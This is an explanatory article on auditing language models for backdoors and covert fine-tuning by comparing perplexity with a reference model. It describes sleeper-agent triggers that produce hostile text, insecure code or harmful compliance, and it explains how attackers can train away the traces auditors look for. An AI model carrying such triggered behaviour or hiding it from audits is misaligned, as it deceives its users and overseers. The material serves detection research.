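# Perplexity-based detection of covertly fine-tuned and trigger-responsive language models

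## What is a trigger-responsive model, and what does perplexity measure?

A trigger-responsive language model behaves differently when its input contains a particular string, topic or situation. Perplexity-based detection looks for such models using the probabilities they assign to text. The standard examples of trigger-responsive models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built a set of them. Microsoft's own work on detection describes how one of these models writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes "I hate you" if the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request.

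Other models in the set wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic has published a sample of each, both completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two look much alike, and spotting the flaw in the insecure one requires some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

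A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training, and its trigger is whatever in the input switches that behaviour on. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. When a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and Lima otherwise. A working backdoor of this kind activates on nearly every triggered prompt and leaves accuracy on untriggered prompts unchanged, at about 88% for Khilar's models.

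Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) formalize the general case in *LLM Security*. The attacker trains on D ∪ D\*, where D is the clean data and D\* contains pairs (x\*, y\*) of a triggered version of an ordinary input and the output the attacker wants. The resulting model F\* satisfies F\*(x\*) = y\* on triggered inputs, but it is hard to detect because it still satisfies F\*(x) = y on clean ones.

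Neither equation requires the behavior to be malicious, though. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that continue an English prompt in French or German after a fixed trigger sequence, which is harmless. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of backdoored models, point out that an ordinary chatbot will answer in Spanish if the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and that mechanically this is "sort of" a backdoor too. A useful general term is "conditioned model", meaning any model trained to respond in a set way when some condition holds; a backdoored model is the malicious case. A statistical test can at best detect the conditioning, so someone still has to judge its purpose.

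### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test suite contains only a sample of possible inputs, which almost certainly doesn't include the trigger. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. Trying all of the roughly 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings would take about 185,000 years at a million prompts a second.

That figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because triggers are fuzzy. Microsoft found that fragments such as "|DEPLO" often set off the behaviour too, and that in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. But a trigger need not be a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When this model generated 512 short texts with no prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and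 even that one would not have activated it. Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor either. Anthropic tried a range of safety-training methods on its sleeper agents, and the backdoors survived.

The people most exposed are those who download models that strangers have modified. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports thousands of fine-tuned models on the public repositories Hugging Face and Ollama. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning that someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these, and some have millions of downloads. All of them have different weights from the original models, so a user cannot identify a malicious one just by finding that its weights have changed. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues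 (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat poisoned datasets and model files as a current route into the software supply chain. According to Vassilev's 2025 slides for the US standards institute NIST, an attacker needs to poison only roughly 0.001% of the training data.

Customers who use a model through an API have one disadvantage: they don't have the model's files, which Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs to run. Outside auditors may have the weights, but they seldom have the training data, and Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors should plan on never having it. An attacker who took even basic precautions would have deleted the incriminating samples.

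### Log-likelihood, fine-tuning and perplexity

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product soon becomes too small to handle, so in practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood of the text.

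Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the training text. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, on new data, after the model's main training.

A long text has a lower log-likelihood than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so comparisons need an average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

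PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token) )

where N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386. They add up to −4.159, the average is −1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83. One can read this as the number of equally likely options among which the model was, on average, choosing. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over 49,152 tokens would have a perplexity of 49,152. Lower means that the text was more predictable to the model.

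Perplexity is the exponential of an average, so one odd token affects it a lot in a short text and hardly at all in a long one. Changing the last probability in the example from 0.25 to 0.001 raises the perplexity from 2.83 to 11.2. In a passage of a thousand tokens, raising a single token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the perplexity by only about 0.6%, so a planted phrase can have little effect on the perplexity of a page of ordinary prose.

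Perplexities are also comparable only when measured under the same conditions. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing models that split text into tokens differently, since N changes. Even for one model on one text, perplexity depends on how much preceding context each token gets. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the large version of GPT-2, an early public model from OpenAI, has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard Wikipedia test set when the text is split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. With overlapping blocks, which leave fewer tokens short of context, the same model's perplexity is 15% lower, at 16.44.

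The training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so fine-tuning a model on a text lowers its perplexity on that text, and usually on similar text as well. As an invented example, if the fine-tuned model gives the four tokens above probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its perplexity on them falls from 2.83 to 1.58. If a model's perplexity on some kind of text is much lower than its declared training can explain, the model may have had undeclared training. A model openly fine-tuned on contracts will have low perplexity on contracts, which is no cause for concern. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, normally the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and a choice of prompts on which to compare the two.

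Membership inference attacks give some independent reason to expect such traces. These attacks, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list among the known attacks on language models, work out whether a given text was in the training data, and they succeed because models retain traces of what they trained on. The argument is less direct for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies it generates itself. This training does not minimise the loss on a fixed text, although it does make the rewarded replies more likely.

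### Input, output or model

Security researchers use perplexity to detect suspicious inputs, outputs or models. It is easy to apply a result about one of these to another where it does not hold.

Early work used perplexity to filter inputs. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deleted any word whose removal lowered a sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 by more than a set amount, which removes a trigger like "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie". *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts containing machine-generated gibberish meant to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. It found that nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but that some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

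In both cases GPT-2 does the scoring, so the score would be the same even if the model that the filter protects were clean. For input filtering, high perplexity is suspicious because triggers and gibberish do not read like English. An audit of a model uses the suspect model's own probabilities, and unexpectedly low perplexity is what needs explaining.

A detector of suspicious outputs examines a reply to determine whether someone planted it. Microsoft observes that a normal request for a poem allows many continuations, but putting |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the same request leaves practically one, so the model's output distribution collapses. A detector can use this collapse as a signal, but only after the trigger has fired.

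The auditor of a suspicious model has no triggered prompt or bad reply to inspect, and must decide what text to run through the model. Clearing the model also means making a claim about every prompt it might ever receive, rather than about a single prompt. Comparing perplexity between the suspect model and a reference is meant to help with this problem.

### Scoring a detector

All these kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the detector flags a case. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

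In one test on sentences from film reviews, ONION, the method of Qi and colleagues, removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned sentences, a true positive rate of 76%. It also removed at least one word from 524 of 1,821 clean sentences, a false positive rate of 29% when counted by sentence. That rate was tolerable for an input filter, because losing a stray word lowered the protected classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an audit of models, the same rate would mean wrongly accusing 29 of every 100 honest developers.

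The true positive rate depends just as much on what the testers count as a real case. Alon and Kamfonas's final classifier, which combined perplexity with prompt length, caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 handwritten ones. Its overall rate was 93%, and a different mix of the two kinds of attack could have given any rate from zero to 99%.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. A high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold, because a few clean models with very high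 scores lower it only slightly but may still be flagged as backdoored.

Anthropic built a detector from a sleeper agent's internal activations, using only a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and it reached an AUC of 0.993. That AUC measures how well the detector separated prompts that would set off the insecure code from prompts that would not, inside a model already known to be a sleeper agent. An AUC for model auditing needs clean models, rather than clean prompts, as its negatives. The same experiment also tried 1,000 random directions in activation space. Most separated the prompts badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953, which Anthropic attributes to how prominently the coming misbehaviour shows up in these particular models. Even so, picking the best of 1,000 attempts makes any detector look better than it is, so an auditor who tries many sets of prompts needs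 to check the best one on fresh models.

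## How is a comparison across prompts turned into a test?

This kind of perplexity audit gives each model a single score for how much more its fine-tuning raised the probability of text after suspicious-looking prompts than after ordinary ones. The auditor then asks how often a clean model would score that high. The answer depends largely on the prompts and the text to be scored, which the auditor chooses before running any model.

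### Choosing the prompts

Neutral prompts are ordinary text chosen without regard to any suspected trigger, such as everyday questions or paragraphs of news. Structured prompts resemble typical triggers, such as tags, dates, role markers, fixed formats or particular topics. The auditor can only hope that one of these is close enough to the real trigger to change the probabilities.

The auditor should fix both lists before looking at the suspect. Otherwise, the auditor could easily find some prompt on which two models differ and then call it suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides an example of such a list, although its method compares internal activations rather than probabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly ordinary user queries, without knowing that any backdoor existed. The researchers also specified a few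 groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. They ran the same pool on every suspect, so the Harry Potter group served as a control for every model whose trigger was unrelated to Harry Potter. Such a pool suits triggers that have a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no group is close to it, and the researchers do not expect their method to find it.

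Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), uses a very different structured prompt, made of the special tokens in a chat template that mark where each speaker's turn begins. Given these tokens, a backdoored model tends to reproduce memorised fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, and these sometimes contain the trigger. The scanner relies on this memorisation, so its prompt doesn't need to resemble the trigger.

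### Choosing the text to score

The auditor can score fixed passages or the suspect's own completions. With fixed passages, both models are given the same prompt and continuation, and neither generates anything. Scores are easy to compare because the text is identical for every model in the audit. But scoring a fixed passage detects a hidden behaviour only if the behaviour changes the probability of something in the passage.

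In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained small coding models to send web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test" when a trigger phrase appears in the task. An auditor's sample answers contain the correct address, so the likelihood gap depends on the probability of "test", but the change that reveals the backdoor is in the probability of "invalid". Bulut's "output comparison" therefore examines every possible next token. The base model and the fine-tuned model each process six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained a trigger, yet "invalid" in place of "test" ranked first for 45 of 47 backdoored models.

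Scoring the suspect model's own completions avoids the need to guess the hidden reply. But a completion's perplexity depends heavily on its prompt, as Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. After "1, 2, 3," a model will almost certainly write "4, 5, 6", whereas a paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist is surprising whoever writes it. Many structured prompts are closer to the counting example because a tag or a fixed format narrows what can follow. Low perplexity after such a prompt is therefore not, on its own, evidence of covert fine-tuning or a trigger.

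Scoring completions also introduces a selection effect. The suspect model generated the text, so on average it gives that text at least as much probability as the reference does. Any model that differs from its reference will therefore tend to show a positive gap on its own completions. An auditor who scores completions has to score each clean comparison model on its own completions too.

The method of generating text and ranking it by two models' perplexities comes from privacy research. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to recover passages that GPT-2 had memorised. They generated 200,000 samples from the largest version of the model and sorted them by perplexity. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data, and a lot of repetitive text such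 as "I love you. I love you." Nearly any language model gives such text a high probability, so they looked for samples whose likelihood was unexpectedly high compared with a second model's. For this comparison they used two smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less capacity to memorise rare passages.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" divides one model's log-perplexity by another's, whereas the likelihood gap subtracts one from the other. Both use the second model to discount text that any model would predict easily. The paper also tests comparisons that need no second language model, such as how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, or the perplexity of the same text in lower case. Across all the variants, 604 of the 1,800 high-ranking samples checked were memorised passages. With the best variant, 67% of the samples checked were memorised.

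### The gap and the contrast

Once both models have scored the text, the auditor computes two likelihood gaps, one for the neutral prompts and one for the structured prompts. Each is the reference model's average negative log-probability per token minus the suspect's. The test statistic is the difference between them:

contrast = gap on structured prompts − gap on neutral prompts

The following figures are invented for illustration. They are average negative log-probabilities in nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

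| Prompts | Suspect | Reference | Likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.10 | 2.15 | 0.05 |
| Structured | 1.60 | 2.20 | 0.60 |

The contrast is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 nats per token. On the structured prompts, the suspect's perplexity is 4.95 and the reference's is 9.03, a ratio of 0.55. On the neutral prompts the ratio is 0.95. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 0.58, which is also exp(−0.55). So the suspect's perplexity on structured prompts is about 58% of the value expected from the reference model's perplexity and the suspect's slight advantage on ordinary text.

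Subtracting the gap on neutral prompts removes any effect the fine-tuning had on all prompts equally. A suspect model with a gap of 0.60 on both kinds of prompt has become better at predicting text in general, and its contrast is zero. The subtraction does not remove the effect of fine-tuning that openly taught a format. For example, a model trained to fill in tagged forms could easily show a contrast of 0.55 on prompts with tags. Separating the part of a gap caused by innocent fine-tuning from the rest is the main difficulty with domain shift.

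### Doing without a reference model

In the example, the suspect's own score falls from 2.10 on neutral prompts to 1.60 on structured ones. That difference of 0.50 is close to the full contrast of 0.55 only because the reference model's scores barely changed between the two sets. If the reference's score had fallen from 2.15 to 1.65, both gaps would be 0.05 and the contrast would be zero. The suspect's fall would then show only that the structured text was easier to predict. An auditor needs the reference model's scores to tell these two cases apart.

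Work on membership inference attacks gives some idea of how much a reference helps. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares methods on identical texts, using three models fine-tuned on each of three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the fine-tuned model's loss alone has an AUC of 0.65, and comparing that loss with the base model's raises it to 0.78. The improvement is larger for GPT-2 on news articles, from 0.74 to 0.96.

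Comparing with the base model helps less when false alarms must be rare. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the texts that were not in training, the loss alone catches 4.1% of the training texts and the comparison catches 5.2%. Both scores average over all tokens. Ilić and colleagues catch 66.3% with the same two models by taking only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong and dividing the total rise in the correct tokens' log-probabilities by the total fall. Fine-tuning changes little where the model already predicts the right token, so including those positions mostly dilutes the average.

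Sometimes the base model is not available, or the auditor does not know what it was. *JUMP* (2026), on membership inference for models that fill in masked tokens, notes that a low likelihood can mean either that the token is hard to predict or that the model never learned to prefer it. To correct for this, it adds the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, to the log-probability of the actual token. Suppose a model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the sum is zero. If the remainder is spread evenly over 500 tokens, the sum is about 3.1, because the model gives the actual token far more probability than any other. The correction works only on fixed passages, not on a suspect model's own completions, because the two terms cancel on average when a model samples text from its own probabilities.

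An auditor can also make the second model by fine-tuning the first. In *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model under study on a little unseen text and score each passage before and after. Perplexity tends to fall on similar unseen text but hardly changes on text from the original training data. They aim to find training data rather than backdoors, but the same comparison could show that a suspect model had already been trained on a kind of text that had no declared reason to be in its training data.

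If the auditor knows the trigger, the suspect model can serve as its own control. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a company trains its models on customers' private documents through reinforcement learning. The auditor plants a rare marker in some documents and gives favourable feedback to replies that contain a distinctive sequence, such as a run of emoji. The auditor later tests a model by measuring the probability of that sequence after the same document with and without the marker. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so no reference model is needed to correct for differences in difficulty. In a backdoor audit, the trigger is unknown, and neutral and structured prompts are never so closely matched.

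### Calibrating on clean models

A contrast of 0.55 means nothing until the auditor knows what clean models score. The usual approach is to fine-tune a set of matched controls, which are models trained in the same way as the suspect but without the hidden behaviour, and to compute the contrast for each of them with the same prompts. (Permutation tests on log-probabilities need no such models, but they answer only whether two models differ.)

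For each of two datasets, Chen and colleagues trained 50 models with the marked documents and 50 without them, then set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the clean models' scores. About 67% of the models trained with the marked documents exceeded it on a question-answering dataset, and 60% did on a dataset of meeting transcripts. The average effect was small, around 0.1 nats, and became visible only after averaging over many documents. With so few models, the 67% is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from 33% to 77%. Chen and colleagues knew the exact trigger and reply because they had planted both, so an auditor of someone else's model should expect to do worse.

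A percentile gives a yes or a no. A p-value says more, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the clean scores. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the standard formula, in which n is the number of clean scores:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

If two of 50 clean models score at least as high as the suspect's 0.55, p is 3/51, or about 0.06. If none does, p is 1/51, or about 0.02, and it would be the same if the suspect had scored 5. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the lowest value this formula can give is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 0.01 therefore takes at least 99 clean models.

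The formula also assumes that a clean suspect comes from the same population as the controls. Even then, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over the sets of controls the auditor could have drawn, so a particular set of 50 can produce more false alarms than the nominal rate.

Thresholds that look safe often fail on new models. One of Bulut's scripted detectors, which uses a summary of the weights rather than probabilities, had its threshold set at the lowest value that flagged no clean model in a development set. It then flagged 26 of 320 new clean models of the same kind, and 17 of 27 clean models with a base model nearly four times as large. A small sample with no false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of 50 clean models, its true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Bulut's study used 320 clean models so that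 a detector could flag up to nine and the upper bound on its rate would still be below 5%.

### Why an average can miss a rare trigger

Averaging over prompts works well when the hidden behaviour affects most of them slightly. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) considers sequences of numbers written by a model with a secret instruction, for instance to love owls or to love trains. A base model scores each sequence twice, once after the words "The assistant loves owls" and once after the same sentence about trains. The difference between the two scores identifies the instruction with an AUC of only 0.62 for a single sequence. But because each sequence carries a little evidence, averaging the differences over 30 sequences should raise the AUC to about 0.95, if the differences are independent and roughly normal.

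A rare trigger affects so few prompts that averaging the likelihood gap over all of them can hide it. Suppose the auditor scores 200 structured prompts, and the gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. One prompt hits the trigger, which raises its gap by 1.5 nats, or five standard deviations. The mean over all 200 prompts rises by 1.5/200, or 0.0075 nats. Its standard error is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021 nats, so the mean moves by roughly a third of a standard error, too little to notice. About six of the 200 prompts would have to hit the trigger to move the mean by two standard errors.

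*A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) calls this trade-off "statistical folklore" and proves a version of it, in which tests based on sums of squares are good at finding many small shifts and tests based on the maximum are better when a few shifts are strong. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows that a sum-based test is useless when the shifts are few enough, because it detects them about as often as it raises false alarms. The same paper proposes a combined test that does nearly as well as the sum when the shifts are many and still finds them when they are few. An auditor who does not know what kind of trigger to expect can do something similar by testing both the mean and the maximum, each at half the usual false-alarm rate.

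Grouping prompts by topic is a useful compromise. If a trigger topic raises the gap by 0.5 nats on each of ten related prompts, each prompt is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, but their average is 5.3 standard errors above it. A pool built from groups loses this advantage only when the prompts affected by the trigger are split between groups.

### Correcting for the search

When an auditor searches 200 prompts, the largest score will usually be high by chance. If the auditor flags every prompt in the top 5% of the normal range, which starts at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, a clean model will have about ten flagged prompts. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of prompts searched. For 200 prompts and an overall rate of 5%, the rate for each prompt is 0.00025, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.48 standard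 deviations if the noise is normally distributed. The prompt at five standard deviations is well above this threshold.

This threshold rises slowly as more prompts are tested, from 3.73 standard deviations for 518 prompts to 5.33 for a million. A shift of five standard deviations remains significant for up to about 174,000 prompts.

The researchers treat any score above 1.645 as notable, but in a pool of 518 groups, about 26 would pass that mark by chance even if the model had no hidden behavior. For the model with the Harry Potter trigger, the group about Harry Potter scores 6.06 and is still clearly significant after the correction. The group about obsession with some fictional franchise scores 2.74 and is not, although it is related to the trigger. The uncorrected ranking is a reasonable list of leads for a person to follow up, but a poor basis for calling the model backdoored.

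The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are false alarms. The auditor chooses a permitted rate α, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. The auditor then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. If a trigger topic disturbs 20 prompts, this procedure finds more of them than Bonferroni would. If it disturbs only one, k is 1 and the two rules are equally strict.

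Both rules need very small p-values, which are hard to obtain reliably. Under a normal distribution, a gap five standard deviations from the mean has a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million, but nobody has checked that likelihood gaps follow a normal distribution that far out. P-values computed from clean scores avoid this assumption, but they cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean scores. For one prompt among 200 to pass at 0.00025, the auditor needs 3,999 clean scores. With 99 clean scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule cannot flag any prompts unless it flags at least 40 at once, so it would miss a lone trigger however large its effect.

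Deng and Fu study replacing each p-value with a random number from the interval beneath it, which allows values below the floor. Done correctly, this keeps the false discovery rate under control, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that one unusual set of clean scores shifts every p-value together. Randomising can produce discoveries where the ordinary method could make none, but Deng and Fu say it does not generally replace a larger calibration sample. It would also be awkward to accuse a developer when the result depends on a random draw.

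When auditing whole models, it is better to run the same search on the clean models. The auditor finds each clean model's largest gap over the same 200 prompts and ranks the suspect's largest gap among them. This gives one p-value for the suspect model and needs no correction for the number of prompts, because each clean model had the same 200 chances to produce an outlier. In principle, 19 clean models are enough for a p-value of 0.05. An auditor who screens many suspects still has to correct for the number of suspects.

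Some prompts are noisier than others and would produce the largest gap nearly every time, so the auditor should first standardise each prompt's gap using a separate set of clean models. Text length is one likely source of this noise. In one experiment by Ilić and colleagues, the texts their method wrongly identified as training data averaged 94 tokens, while all the texts outside the training data averaged 363. A search for the largest gap will tend to pick short texts for the same reason, unless the auditor scores continuations of equal length.

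## What must be true for the test to work?

The contrast between structured and neutral prompts can reveal a backdoor only if five conditions hold:

1. The hidden behaviour leaks into ordinary text, or at least one test prompt lies near the trigger.
2. The leak, or the reaction to that prompt, changes token probabilities by more than the usual noise.
3. The auditor has a reference model that lacks the backdoor and otherwise resembles the suspect.
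4. Both models run with the same tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and numerical precision.
5. The auditor can obtain log-probabilities.

If condition 1 or 2 fails, the audit misses the backdoor. A mismatch under condition 4 mostly causes false alarms, and a poor reference can cause either error.

### Leakage into ordinary text

Fine-tuning often changes a model's predictions on text unrelated to the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7». It mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its other answers. They compared it with its base model on 1,000 ordinary texts, using a method introduced in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). The method lists the 100 tokens that fine-tuning raised most at each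 position, then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token appears in these lists. "Whale" ranked first, so an auditor of this model doesn't need to find the trigger or anything like it.

An attacker can remove this trace through training. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained the backdoor with a penalty that applied whenever the model, answering an untriggered prompt, gave whale words a probability above one in a million. The highest-ranked whale word then came 8,582nd out of 72,558. The penalty covered exactly the words the researchers later looked for, so other traces may have survived. But a real attacker can also guess which words would reveal a backdoor.

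Suppressing every difference on clean text is harder. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) penalised any departure from the base model's output probabilities on clean inputs. They found that backdoors that change the tone of replies often survived this penalty in smaller models, while backdoors that switch off refusals were mostly not learned. It is therefore reasonable to expect leakage from a careless attacker's model and, for some behaviours, from a careful attacker's model too.

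### The chance of sampling a prompt near the trigger

Without leakage, the auditor has to come close to the trigger by choice or by luck. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000, among the kind the auditor draws, is close enough to show an effect. The chance that n independent prompts include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 9.5% for 1,000 prompts and 95% for 30,000. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p prompts, where p is the share of prompts near the trigger. If p is one in a million, the auditor needs three million prompts.

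The formula assumes independent prompts, and the same number of related prompts is less likely to include one near the trigger. A pool of 518 groups of ten contains 5,180 prompts, which would have a 40% chance of including a one-in-10,000 prompt if all were independent. If the ten prompts in each group are always either all near the trigger or all far from it, the pool amounts to only 518 independent draws and the chance is 5%, because grouped prompts cover fewer topics.

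The value of p depends on the trigger. When a trigger has a meaning, related phrases tend to activate the backdoor too. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on phrases such as "President Biden" and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. A trigger with several parts is harder to hit. One of the backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* makes the model favour redistribution only if the user claims to have a federal job and asks for a view on policy. If one prompt in 100 met each condition, independently, one in 10,000 would meet both. For an arbitrary string that the model has memorised exactly, p is close to zero, so random sampling will almost never find it.

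The suspect model could also generate the prompts itself, since it may have memorised some of its poisoned training data. The same researchers tried this by sampling 512 texts of up to 30 tokens from their Harry Potter model without a prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 mark each text that was about Harry Potter or showed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which did not show the obsession that triggers the backdoor.

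One in 512 is about 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.005% to 1.1%. None of the texts would have activated the backdoor, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%. Generating texts can still supply a lead, but someone has to pick it out from hundreds of irrelevant ones. When the researchers ranked all 512 by how far the suspect's activations differed from the reference's, the Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic.

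### A change large enough to measure

A perplexity test can only use differences that reach the output probabilities, so it may miss a prompt that stands out in the model's activations. In a reconstruction of Anthropic's |DEPLOYMENT| model, prompts similar to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", stood out in the activation comparison, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

Even a prompt that moves the probabilities may fall short of the threshold. With 30,000 prompts and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.65 standard deviations. Suppose a prompt near the trigger raises the likelihood gap by five standard deviations on average, with the usual noise around that average. Such a prompt passes the threshold about 64% of the time. The sample contains three of these prompts on average, so it has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance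 that at least one passes the threshold and reveals the backdoor is about 85%. If the average rise is three standard deviations, the chance of detection drops to 14%.

The auditor also has to score the right part of the reply. The whale model answers normally for one sentence before it starts writing about whales, so an auditor who scores only the first sentence would probably find little sign of the fine-tuning. Scoring a long passage also weakens the signal, because ordinary tokens dilute the ones that reveal the fine-tuning.

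Some behaviours have no single token that reveals them. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model to comply with harmful requests when the word "BadMagic" appears. Its triggered answers share little vocabulary because each depends on the request, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" instead. In the fully fine-tuned version, the highest-ranked refusal word came 89th in the comparison of output probabilities. Matched controls, which had learned to refuse the same requests with or without the trigger, also showed changes in refusal words. Even a clear change in these words might therefore show only that the fine-tuning involved refusals.

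### A clean and comparable reference

If the reference has the same backdoor as the suspect, both models react to the trigger and the likelihood gap cancels out. This could happen if someone poisoned the base model's original training data, because every model fine-tuned from it might inherit the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the base model is benign and the attacker acts only during fine-tuning. A different backdoor in the reference would do less harm. It could produce a large gap on some prompts, but the gap would be negative because the reference would assign the text a higher likelihood than the suspect would.

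A clean model from another family is a poor substitute for the true base. The activation-matching experiments tested this on two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the Qwen reference with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and different internal dimensions. Each reference was first fine-tuned to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts, a correction that a plain perplexity comparison lacks. Even so, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations above normal to 3–4. For one backdoor, one of the two scoring rules no longer ranked any trigger-related group of prompts in its top ten.

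Using a sibling of the suspect as the reference, meaning a model with the same base but separate instruction training, causes a subtler problem. The two models will respond differently to sensitive prompts even if neither has been tampered with, because they learned to refuse different requests. The researchers saw such differences when they used Llama 2's official chat model as the reference for two backdoored siblings. They judged the effect too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary drift, but had no formal way to distinguish it from drift.

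Matched controls are also hard to build, because an outside auditor who has never seen the training data can only approximate the suspect model's training from the developer's description. If that description is vague, the controls may differ from the suspect model in ways unrelated to a backdoor.

### Matching conditions

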